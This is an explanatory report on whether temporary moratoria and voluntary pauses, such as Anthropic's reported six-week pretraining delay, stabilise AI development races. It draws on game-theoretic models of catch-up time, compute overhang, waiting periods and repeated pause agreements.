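# Do temporary moratoria and voluntary pauses stabilise competitive races?

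## What would it mean for a pause to stabilise a race?

A competitive race is a contest in which each side goes faster, or takes more risk, than it would if its rivals held back. Fishing crews race when each hurries to land the catch before the others do. Depositors race when they rush to withdraw their money from a bank that might otherwise have survived. States have raced to build battleships and nuclear weapons, and companies now race to build more capable AI. The racers may all want a slower contest, but none can get one by slowing down alone.

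A pause stabilises a race, rather than only delaying it, if the competitors have weaker reasons to race once it ends than they would have had without it. Temporary stops have long been used as a remedy. Governments have frozen prices, closed fisheries and shut banks for a few days. States have suspended weapons tests, and scientists have suspended experiments.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and for longer if its safety work had not progressed enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which an AI model learns from very large amounts of data. It uses a lot of compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one at or near the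 highest level of capability at its time. Because capability is hard to define in law, proposals often use training compute as a stand-in.

### Kinds of halt

The meaning of "moratorium" varies between fields. SRM360's *SRM bans and moratoria*, a guide to proposed restrictions on solar geoengineering, defines a moratorium as a temporary prohibition and a ban as a permanent one. In arms control, *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* (Cleobury, 2024) uses the word for a state's voluntary suspension of specific military activities. This report uses *moratorium* for a temporary stop that an authority imposes or that several parties formally agree to, *voluntary pause* for a stop that an actor adopts without any legal duty to do so, and *halt* for either.

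How much a competitor risks by stopping depends on who else stops. In a unilateral pause, one competitor stops alone, as Anthropic did, and those that continue can gain ground. In a mutual pause, all the main competitors stop at once. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a game-theoretic study of AI treaties, discusses a proposal for the United States and China to stop frontier development together in 2035 and restart in 2040. An authority can also order every competitor in its jurisdiction to stop, which protects them from each other but not from rivals outside it.

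Halts also differ in how they end. In March 2023 an open letter called for a fixed-term halt, a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. A statement of October 2025 called for a conditional halt, a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every domain) until there was broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes both appeals. Anthropic's delay has a minimum length, after which the pauser decides when to end it.

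A pause can end on a set date, when a condition is met, or at the pauser's discretion, and each option has a weakness. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that anyone can verify a date, but that developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the time preparing to speed up, and lobbyists can plan their campaigns around the date. A condition can track the danger more closely, but it is harder to verify. Companies with money at stake will try to meet it whether or not doing so serves its purpose, and opponents of the technology may try to keep the limits in place after the danger has passed. Discretion avoids both problems but leaves rivals with little idea of when the pauser will resume.

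Past treaties offer little guidance on the conditions for ending a pause. Finke looked at arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none that specified criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly regulate what happens when one state wants to leave early.

A halt is also different from a slowdown. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose a development speed between zero and one at every moment. Zero is pausing, one is racing, and anything between is a slowdown. A cap on monthly risk, one of the rules that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares, is a slowdown too, because the laboratory slows just enough to stay under the cap. A limit on training compute is also a slowdown, because better data and algorithms keep improving models even when compute is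 capped. Anthropic's chief executive makes the same distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Anthropic's own delay halted one activity and slowed the company's development as a whole. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and would recover part of the lost time. Any claim that a halt worked or failed therefore has to specify which activity stopped.

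The question excludes permanent bans because they never end, so there is no later period in which to check whether the race has calmed. In practice, the line between temporary and permanent is not always clear. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten about a 2023 debate on pausing AI, relays Matthew Barnett's point that some supposedly temporary moratoria became permanent, including those on above-ground nuclear testing and some kinds of genetic engineering.

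### Why rivals race when they would rather not

Judging whether a pause changed the reasons to race requires some idea of what those reasons are. Game theorists mostly use two models, both of which have two rivals who each choose between racing and holding back.

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side gains by racing whatever the other does. A side that races wins if its rival holds back, and avoids being left behind if its rival races too. So both race, even though both would prefer that neither did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this view of the AI race to people who favour racing towards artificial general intelligence, and disputes it.

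In a *trust dilemma*, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race.

| What happens to one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| It races while the rival holds back | best | second |
| Both hold back | second | best |
| Both race | third | third |
| It holds back while the rival races | worst | worst |

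The two rankings differ only in the order of the top two rows, but this changes what a halt has to accomplish. In a trust dilemma, a halt only has to change expectations. If both sides keep it and each can see that the other did, each has reason to expect restraint next time and no longer has a motive to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, expecting restraint doesn't remove that motive, because a side that is sure its rival will hold back can safely race and win. The halt must therefore change the payoffs, for instance by setting up inspections that continue after it ends and catch cheating before the head start becomes useful.

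*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) calls the stag hunt the easier problem because any adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt. Repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt, since rivals who expect to meet again can reward restraint and punish cheating.

Which of the two describes AI is disputed. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue from the racers' own premises that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a state that races invites a pre-emptive attack, risks losing control of something that could defeat its own army, and may concentrate enough power at home to end its democracy. A state that cares mainly about survival should therefore prefer that nobody race. The argument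 depends heavily on the premise that states care mainly about survival and see these dangers as serious. A government that wants dominance, or that thinks the dangers are small, could accept everything else and still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

In a preprint, Roussel and colleagues model two states that can each pause or race. The outcome depends most on how much harm each state thinks a loss of control would cause, relative to the value of winning. When the perceived harm is low and the rivals are nearly level, a race is the only stable outcome. When it is higher, a mutual pause holds in some cases if the two trust each other, and in others both pause regardless. Under some conditions, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. A halt or an accident could therefore move the same rivals from one of these situations to another by changing their view of the danger.

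### Three tests for a halt

The cases in later sections are very different from each other, so it helps to put the same questions to each of them:

1. **Keeping.** Did the parties keep the halt while it lasted, or did the activity continue in secret or move somewhere the halt did not reach?
2. **Rebound.** How much of the held-back activity returned afterwards?
3. **Reasons.** Did the competitors' reasons to race change?

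Only the test of reasons measures stabilisation directly, but it is also the hardest to apply because researchers have to infer motives from what competitors did later: whether they sped up again, signed an agreement, or dismantled the means to race. The other two tests provide some of that evidence. If many parties cheated, the pause can hardly have built trust. A large rebound suggests that the old reasons for racing survived, but doesn't prove it, because competitors may clear a backlog once and then compete less intensely.

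A rebound can happen even when nobody intends it. *Pause For Thought* gives the standard AI example, a compute overhang. Chips keep getting faster and cheaper during a pause on training, so when the pause ends, laboratories can make in one jump the progress they would otherwise have made gradually.

### A worked example

Take a race that advances 10 units a month. Without a halt it goes from 0 to 120 in a year. Now suppose it stops for the first six months and then resumes. Its position at month 12 depends on the speed at which it restarts:

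- At the old 10 units a month it reaches 60. The delay is permanent.
- At 20 units a month it reaches 120. The rebound is complete.
- At 15 units a month it reaches 90. The rebound is partial.

If $r$ is the share of the held-back progress that returns by month 12, the position that month is $60 + 60r$, with $r$ equal to 0, 1 and ½ in the three cases. A race that continues at 15 units a month catches up with the no-halt path at month 18, so a partial rebound at month 12 may be a full rebound still under way.

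These figures don't show who is winning. Suppose they describe the leader, and a follower starts 30 units behind. Without a halt, both advance 10 units a month and the leader is still 30 units ahead at the end of the year. If the leader halts, the follower might ignore the halt and speed up to 12 units a month, perhaps because it hires the leader's impatient engineers. Or it might stop as well, lose its investors, and restart at only 5 units a month.

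| Leader's rebound | Leader at month 12 | Follower kept going at 12 a month | Follower stopped, restarted at 5 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | follower ahead by 54 | leader ahead by 60 |
| Partial | 90 | follower ahead by 24 | leader ahead by 90 |
| Complete | 120 | leader ahead by 6 | leader ahead by 120 |

In every row the gap between competitors can close or widen, whatever the size of the rebound, and competitors care a lot about that gap. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the AI industry that summer to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. He doesn't dwell on the problem this creates for the leader. The cars stay in the same order but bunch up, so the leader loses a margin that it may have spent the whole race building.

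A halt can be worth having even if it doesn't stabilise the race. Suppose safety research adds one unit of knowledge every month, with or without a halt. Without a halt, the leader reaches capability 60 at month 6, with 6 units of safety knowledge. With a halt, it reaches 60 at month 9 if the rebound is complete, month 10 if it is partial and month 12 if there is none, so it has 9, 10 or 12 units by then. This gain doesn't require the rivals to want to race any less. But the benefit can be temporary. With a complete rebound, the leader reaches 120 at month 12, the same as without a halt, and it goes from 60 to 120 in three months instead of six.

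Gan's more elaborate model illustrates the same point. In it, a 12-month mutual pause during which safety research continues lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, even though both countries resume development afterwards. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates, and they assume that the danger ends once either country reaches the final level of capability. If the follower also continues to that level, even a 24-month pause leaves the probability at 79%.

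Any such benefit depends on someone using the time. Amodei objected to the 2023 proposals, arguing that the models of that period were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because current models give researchers much more to study. He runs one of the competitors, so he has a stake in the question, but he does identify what a delay has to produce if the race itself stays the same, namely a better understanding of the risks.

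### Compared with what?

The effect of a halt should be measured against where the race would have been without it, because the race would have kept advancing. Without a halt, it would have reached 120 units by month 12. Compared with that, one version of the halt held the race back by 60 units, another by 30 and another by none. Comparing month 12 with the day before the halt, when the position was 0, would make every version look like a failure, because all three positions are higher than 0.

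In a crisis, the opposite error is to credit a halt with calm that would have returned anyway. Authorities tend to impose halts when activity is most frantic, and frantic activity often subsides by itself. If a bank closes on Tuesday during a run that would have ended by Thursday, a quiet reopening on Friday is little evidence that the closure worked. Rivals may also lose interest in a race during a halt for unrelated reasons, such as a smaller prize or a lack of money.

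AI adds the complication that the pace was already rising. WPXI reports that in the autumn of 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Suppose the race in the example would have doubled its speed at month 6 even without a halt, reaching 180 units by month 12. A race that stops for six months and restarts at 20 units a month reaches 120, which looks like a complete rebound to anyone who expected the old pace to continue. But there was no rebound, because the race is still 60 units below the true baseline, the same amount the halt held back.

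## How much ground does a lone pauser lose, and does the lost progress come back?

A leader that stops alone stays ahead of its nearest follower for longer than the size of its lead suggests. If the follower did all of its own research, a leader six months ahead could stop for six months before the follower caught up. It can stop for longer because followers also copy. They hire the leader's staff, learn or steal its algorithms, and train their models on the outputs of the leader's models, a technique called distillation. This flow of knowledge from leader to follower, called *diffusion*, weakens once the leader stops because less and less remains to copy, and the follower's progress slows.

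### The follower's catch-up time

Gan derives a formula for the *catch-up time*, the number of months a leader can stand still before the follower reaches it. Let $G$ be the gap in capability between them. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount $a$ of the gap each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share $\delta$ of whatever gap remains. When the leader stops, the gap therefore changes at the rate

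$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -a - \delta G.$$

From a starting gap of $G_0$, the solution is

$$G(t) = \left(G_0 + \frac{a}{\delta}\right)e^{-\delta t} - \frac{a}{\delta}.$$

The follower draws level when $G(t)$ reaches zero, which happens when $e^{\delta t} = 1 + \delta G_0/a$. Write $u$ for $\delta G_0/a$, the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

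$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln(1+u).$$

Suppose the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the halt. It was then advancing at $a + \delta G_0$ a month, so its lag was $G_0/(a + \delta G_0)$ months. The ratio of the catch-up time to that lag is $(1+u)\ln(1+u)/u$. As diffusion goes to zero, this ratio goes to 1, and the follower takes six months to close a six-month lead. When $u$ is 3.9, the ratio is about 2, and closing the same lead takes 12 months.

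The earlier example of a race at 10 units a month makes the mechanism easier to see. A six-month lead is 60 units. Rounding $u$ up to 4, the follower gets 8 of its 10 monthly units from diffusion and 2 from its own research. After the leader stops, the follower's progress looks like this:

| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research |
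|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 35 | 4.7 | 2 |
| 6 | 19 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 9 | 8 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The follower closes half the gap in the first four months and needs eight more for the rest.

The 12 months is a guess that Gan took, along with the size of the lead, from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of policy proposals from a group that forecasts AI development. The group put the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months, and guessed that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Gan worked backwards from these judgments to find how much diffusion they imply. Diffusion has to supply 80% of the follower's progress if the lead is six months, 94% if it is four months, and 58% if it is eight.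 Gan says that the model implies this share and that nobody has measured it directly. The formula is therefore mainly useful for showing that a leader can count on having a year only if it believes that its follower makes most of its progress by copying.

The catch-up time falls quickly from a year as the follower copies less. Gan also runs a fuller model, in which compute doubles every six months and better models speed up research. In that model, a follower six months behind that gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion catches up in 12 months. At 41% it needs 7.6 months, and with no diffusion it needs 6.0. A follower with no diffusion but as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months, less than the six-month lead, because it has more compute than the leader had when making the same progress.

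Gan's main example is meant to represent China, which has much less compute than the United States. But two American laboratories with similar budgets are probably closer to the 4.4-month case, and if they are equally capable, the one that pauses alone falls behind on the first day.

A leader can try to delay the follower's catch-up. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. Better protection against theft and distillation would slow diffusion. The AI Futures Project suggests that a country that slows its research while rushing to improve security might end up with a larger lead at the highest levels of capability, because rivals may obtain the results of a leader that races with poor security.

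### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader that slows to a speed $v$ adds $v$ to the gap $G$ each month, while the follower closes it by $a + \delta G$, where $a$ is the speed of the follower's own research. The gap moves towards $(v - a)/\delta$, the level at which the two balance. If $v$ is at least $a$, that level is zero or more and the follower never overtakes. Otherwise the level is negative, and the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader finishes the race first.

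In the example, the follower's own research is worth 2 units a month, so the leader can cut its speed by four-fifths, to match, without being passed. At 1 unit a month, it loses the lead after about 16 months. At half speed, or 5 units a month, it stays in front, but its lead shrinks from 60 units towards 22.5. A long slowdown therefore shortens any full stop the leader might want later, because with a lead near 22.5 units it could stop for only about seven months before the follower caught up.

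In Gan's fuller model, the leader seems to have a lot of room to slow down. The model covers a *takeoff*, the period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates. The takeoff starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader puts half of its compute into capability research and finishes in 18 months. At equal capability, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace, so the leader can cut the share of its compute spent on research to as little as 0.85% without being overtaken. At that share, the takeoff lasts 47 months and the follower catches up just as the leader finishes. At 0.5%, the follower passes the leader after about 20 months.

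Gan's equations probably make losing the lead look more permanent than it is. Real laboratories copy each other, but in the equations only the initial follower learns from its rival, so a leader that is overtaken learns nothing from the laboratory now ahead of it.

### Why some pacing rules raise global risk

The follower can cause a catastrophe even from second place, so keeping the lead does not guarantee safety. In Gan's model, every month that a powerful system is in use adds risk, and so does every step in training a stronger one. Safety research lowers both risks. The table gives the probabilities of catastrophe when the follower races throughout.

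| What the leader does | Global probability of catastrophe | Part that comes from the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 13% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 10% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all compute to customers | 71% | 18% |
| Keeps 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 31% |
| Slows to stay under a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 47% |
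| Uses only older models in its research | 87% | 36% |

The last two rules make things worse than an unrestrained race, even though they reduce the danger from the leader alone from 75% to 65% and 68%. They slow the leader late in the takeoff, when systems are strongest and each month is most dangerous. This gives the follower, whose safety research Gan assumes is half as productive, time to catch up, resulting in two very dangerous programmes instead of one. A fixed limit on research compute avoids this by spreading the delay over the whole takeoff.

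The AI Futures Project holds nearly the opposite view of timing. It objects to fixed compute limits because they gain most of their time at low levels of capability, and it would rather have that time later, when stronger AI could help with safety research. The disagreement is about the follower. Late months are worth more to a leader with nobody close behind, while Gan's result depends on there being a close follower. Gan's result also bears on *waiting periods*, in which a developer may not use a newly trained model to build more capable ones until a set time has passed. These are a form of the older-models rule, though a wait of a few weeks would slow the leader less than a long one.

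The percentages are again illustrative. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk for a leader racing alone come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example". Gan assumed how compute grows and how danger rises with capability. He also assumed that the danger ends when either country finishes. Without that assumption, the risk with a 12-month pause rises from 29% to 94%, compared with 99% for a full-speed race. If the takeoff lasts 36 months, the best lone pause starts almost 15 months in and leaves a 49% risk.

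In this model, a lone 12-month pause gives a risk of 29%, and a mutual pause of the same length gives 27%, so the follower's cooperation hardly changes the risk in the first year. Cooperation does give the leader the option to pause for longer, because a lone leader that pauses for more than 12 months loses its lead.

### The overhang argument

Gan's follower gains on a halted leader, but the leader may recover once it restarts. Critics of the 2023 call for a six-month pause cited this possibility as an objection, arguing that an overhang of unused chips and ideas would make capability jump at the restart. This would make a pause harmful only if the halt ended abruptly, the means of progress kept improving during it, developers quickly turned them into capability, and the resulting jump was worse than steady progress.

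Whether a halt ends abruptly depends a lot on who imposed it. Stein-Perlman (2023), in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if somebody suddenly lifts or evades it and progress can largely return to where it would have been. His colleague Jeffrey Heninger, in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), doubts that governments lift bans suddenly, because legislatures find it easier to pass restrictions than to repeal them. The coalition that won a temporary ban still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the industry that opposed it has less money and influence. This seems right about laws, but it has little bearing on voluntary pauses, because a company that has postponed a training run can start it at any time.

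In an industry-wide halt, the supply of chips and money is also less certain than the objection implies. AI developers are a major market for advanced chips, so Heninger expects a ban on AI progress to slow chip progress as well. A ban would also reduce the excitement that young industries depend on. Investors would move their money elsewhere, students would choose other careers, and the talent would take longer to return than the capital. When only one company stops, its rivals keep buying chips and investors keep funding the field, so the company restarts with better hardware that other people's spending helped to develop. It should therefore recover more of its lost progress than it would after a general halt, unless it loses too many of its staff.

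The 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* attributes almost all of the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI (systems whose aims differ from their makers') to scenarios in which capability rises very fast. On that view, a pause does harm to the extent that it makes such a rise more likely. Heninger, describing the concern about sudden jumps, adds that they would give safety researchers less time with the most advanced models and society less time to get used to them.

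Gan's model is a partial reply, because it includes an overhang. Compute keeps doubling during the leader's pause, and the leader restarts with all of it. The pause still reduces the risk from 80% to 29% if the leader spends it on safety research, but only to 71% if the leader spends it serving customers. So a jump can be worth accepting if the work done beforehand makes later models safer. Nobody knows how much safer that work would make them. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause with compute frozen would cut a lone leader's risk from 75% to 40%, a figure that the AI Futures Project had suggested for a different policy.

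*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that developers who pause and restart too early may have no more time in the critical period than if they had not paused, and perhaps less. An early pause also keeps them from learning when that period will come. The essay favours slowing progress with measures that regulators can adjust, such as a cap that rises over time or a tax with a variable rate.

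Even advocates of slowing down worry about overhang after a long halt. The AI Futures Project describes unused compute as "dry tinder" that could cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. It is less worried about this with domestic pacing, which it expects to last a year or so at most.

### Have other technologies jumped after a pause?

Heninger looked for precedents in two datasets, one with 135 entries on the cost and production of technologies and another with 21 case studies of technical progress. He went through several hundred graphs looking for a steady trend, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the trend. An episode counted as overhang only if an outside event, such as a war or a ban, caused the pause and better inputs caused the later growth. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and then legalised again.

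He found one case in which the lost progress almost came back. The land speed record stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other uses. Meanwhile, engine makers developed the jet for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get a jet engine until after 1958, and a jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963. The record then rose very rapidly for two years, almost reaching its pre-war trend, before it stopped rising again. The pattern fits the theory, but few people were spending much money on land speed records. If the records had been more valuable, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car much sooner.

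Progress in optical cables fits the expected pattern better, with a clear trend, a pause and a full recovery. But the pause had a technical cause. The move from the third generation of cables to the fourth needed three changes to work at once, so it came late and brought a large improvement. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as physicists exhausted one design and invented the next. Neither case shows what happens when someone stops a technology that could have continued.

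Heninger couldn't find comparable figures for alcohol production costs around Prohibition, which looked like a better test because manufacturing methods improved while the United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Heninger also points to nuclear power, where building costs fell in the 1960s and then rose as regulation tightened. Supporters of nuclear power hope that lighter regulation would bring back the costs of the 1960s, but they don't predict that costs would fall to the level the old trend would have reached by now.

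Heninger concludes that overhang is possible but should not be the default expectation, and that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban. His evidence supports a weaker claim. He found few outside pauses of any kind, so we can infer little from the absence of jumps after them. None of the technologies he studied had an input that improved as fast as AI chips do, and none helped with its own research. Long-run records of cost and performance are also too coarse to show what happens after a pause of a few weeks, the length a company is likely to choose.

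### It depends on which input stops

AI progress depends on several inputs, and a halt rarely stops them all. If compute itself grows more slowly, unused chips don't pile up, and the lost time should be hard to recover. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this case using the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, which implies that algorithms improve more slowly too. As evidence, the paper compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and finds that the time horizon grew with training compute in about the same way in both. This supports the link between compute and capability, but it doesn't test whether a shortage of compute would slow the invention of better algorithms.

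A pause that mainly slows improvements in software efficiency could make a later takeoff faster, according to *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*. A plausible reason is that easy improvements not made during the pause would still be available when AI systems became able to find them quickly.

Anthropic continued its research during its six-week pretraining delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If the estimate is right, about 95% of the six weeks is recovered.

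A postponed training run uses better methods than it would have used on schedule, because researchers keep improving them during the delay with the models they already have. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that algorithmic progress multiplies the value of a given amount of compute by about 3.5 each year. At that rate, six weeks of research makes the same compute go roughly 15% further. UA.News reports Amodei's view that research will recover only part of the lost time. That is compatible with these gains, since Anthropic's next model could appear weeks late while the industry reaches a dangerous level of capability almost on time.

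A waiting period sets a lone pauser back further because it interrupts the loop in which each model helps to build the next. Lifland gives estimates for two milestones: an AI that matches the best human AI researchers, and so fully automates AI research, and an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period, kept throughout takeoff | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
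|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

A 14-day wait before using each new model can eventually set research back by four weeks. Suppose, as an invented example, that each new model makes research 50% faster than the previous one did. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken a little over nine days with the new one, so they lose almost five days. Over six models in a row, they lose 28 days, even though each wait has only a modest effect because the previous model is nearly as good.

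Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In their runs, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. These figures are broadly in line with Lifland's, but the agreement adds little confidence because any error in the shared model would affect both sets of results.

Lifland says his numbers are highly uncertain midpoints of wide distributions. For the longer wait, he assumed that the rule would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, and he calls this generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". If companies could release a series of small improvements without waiting, the delay would be shorter.

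The AI Futures Project also expects limits on the models used for research to have larger effects when takeoff is fast, and its forecasts of that speed vary widely. According to Gan, the group's published forecasts put the median time from automated coding to AI that outperforms human scientists at between 9 and 18 months. They also leave a 10% chance that it takes much longer, more than 3.6 years in one forecast and more than 15.5 years in another. *Quickly, There's No Time* says the group had also just moved its forecasts to earlier dates. Nobody can yet check these delays against an actual takeoff.

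If a company adopts a waiting period alone, even an accurate estimate would show only its own delay, not whether a rival would overtake it. If a 14-day wait delays the company by four weeks by the second milestone, a rival that trails by three weeks and doesn't wait reaches that milestone first.

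## When do rivals have reason to keep a shared pause?

A company that pauses does not fall behind its rivals if they pause too. But each of them can then get ahead by resuming early, and each knows that the others can. Whether they keep a shared pause depends on what a company gains by breaking it, how soon the others find out, and how they respond.

Gan puts numbers on these choices in a game between two countries. Each cell shows what a country gets, given its own choice and its rival's:

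| The country's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Races | 3.2 | 1.0 |

In the table, each country is assumed to value its survival at 1 and sole control of the most powerful AI at 4, and to expect half of that control if both pause or both race. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if neither races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Pausing together is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and racing alone is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan says no evidence guides the values for survival and control, so the table is only an illustration, but anyone can use it to work out exactly what would have to change for a pause to hold.

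### A single decision

Suppose the two countries choose once, at the same time, with no inspectors. Racing brings a country 3.2 instead of 2.5 if its rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 1.0 each, although they would have got 2.5 each if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promising to pause doesn't help unless breaking the promise carries a penalty. The result assumes that neither side can see the other's choice before making its own, and that their choices don't affect what happens later.

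Whether the two governments have reason to keep a pause also depends on how dangerous they think a race is. If both came to put the chance of a country racing alone causing a catastrophe above 34%, instead of at 20%, racing alone would be worth less than 2.5, and the table would describe a trust dilemma. Research done during a pause could therefore stabilise the race without inspections if the findings were alarming, or make it harder to stabilise if they were reassuring.

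*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also presents the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, but for a different reason. It measures a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, because it treats domination as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a future one. The measure leaves out catastrophe, so slowing down for safety can only reduce a state's security. Anyone who thinks governments also fear losing control of AI has reason to reject the formula, and with it most of the paper's case that the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

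### Why a known end date can unravel a pause

Most pauses involve more than one decision. In a one-year pause, for example, both sides might decide each quarter whether to keep pausing, after seeing what the other did the quarter before. Both know that the race resumes at the end of the year.

In the fourth quarter, neither rival has any later cooperation to lose, so the choice is the same as in the single decision, and both race. Both can foresee this in the third quarter. Pausing then wouldn't secure restraint in the fourth, so they race in the third as well. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to the second quarter and then to the first, so the pause collapses on its first day.

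The argument needs strong assumptions. Both sides must know the number of rounds, the payoffs must be the same in every round, and racing must be the only stable outcome of the last round. Each side must also be certain that the other reasons this way, and that the other has the same certainty about them.

In a trust dilemma, both sides pausing and both sides racing are stable outcomes in the last quarter. Each side can therefore promise to pause in that quarter if the other paused in the earlier ones, and will have no reason to break the promise.

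Uncertainty about the rival can also preserve most of the pause. Suppose two quarters remain, and the rival might be a reciprocator, which pauses now and copies its opponent's move in the next quarter. Against a reciprocator, pausing now and racing in the last quarter yields 2.5 + 3.2 = 5.7, which is 1.5 more than the 3.2 + 1.0 = 4.2 from racing in both. Against a rival that always races, pausing first yields 0.4 less than racing in both. Even an entirely selfish country therefore has reason to pause until the last quarter if the chance of facing a reciprocator is at least 0.4/(1.5 + 0.4), or 21%.

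Cheating in the last months of an AI pause may also be less tempting than the table implies. In Gan's example, the pause lasts 36 months and one country is six months behind the other. If the follower starts cheating after month 31.8, it can't overtake before the leader restarts on schedule, so the payoff of 3.2 for an unanswered breakout no longer applies. This protection depends on the gap, because if the two countries are level, a day's head start puts the cheater ahead.

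People often keep cooperating when the theory predicts that cooperation will unravel. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had an economist and a mathematician play a hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and the two often cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes informal experiments from around the same time by Howard Raiffa, whose subjects did not follow backward induction either, whether or not he had tutored them. Such experiments tell us little about governments, because the stakes are tiny and no player can win so decisively that the game stops.

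### Pauses with no known last round

Without a known last round, the rivals can't use backward induction. Each side can then adopt a grim trigger, which means pausing as long as the other does and racing forever if the other ever breaks the pause. The threat is believable because, against a rival that is racing, racing brings 1.0 and pausing brings only 0.6.

Let $w$ be the weight of the next round relative to the current one. It combines a country's patience with its estimate of the chance that there will be a next round. Pausing forever is worth $2.5/(1-w)$. Cheating brings 3.2 once and 1.0 in every round after that. Restraint is at least as good if

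$$\frac{2.5}{1-w} \ge 3.2 + \frac{1.0\,w}{1-w}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad w \ge \frac{3.2-2.5}{3.2-1.0} \approx 0.32.$$

Pausing is worth more than cheating when future payoffs have a weight of 0.5 (5.0 against 4.2), but less when the weight is 0.2 (3.1 against 3.5). The requirement is fairly easy to meet, since a patient country would meet it even if the pause had only an even chance of surviving each review. This is the textbook condition applied to Gan's payoffs. His own game covers one round of decisions and does not solve for repeated renewal, though he notes that renewal could make agreement easier.

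Racing in every round also remains stable, so repetition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. The condition depends on nobody raising a false alarm, because under a grim trigger one mistake ends the pause permanently. It also depends on the other side discovering cheating after one round. If discovery takes two rounds, the cheat collects 3.2 twice, and the required weight rises to 0.56.

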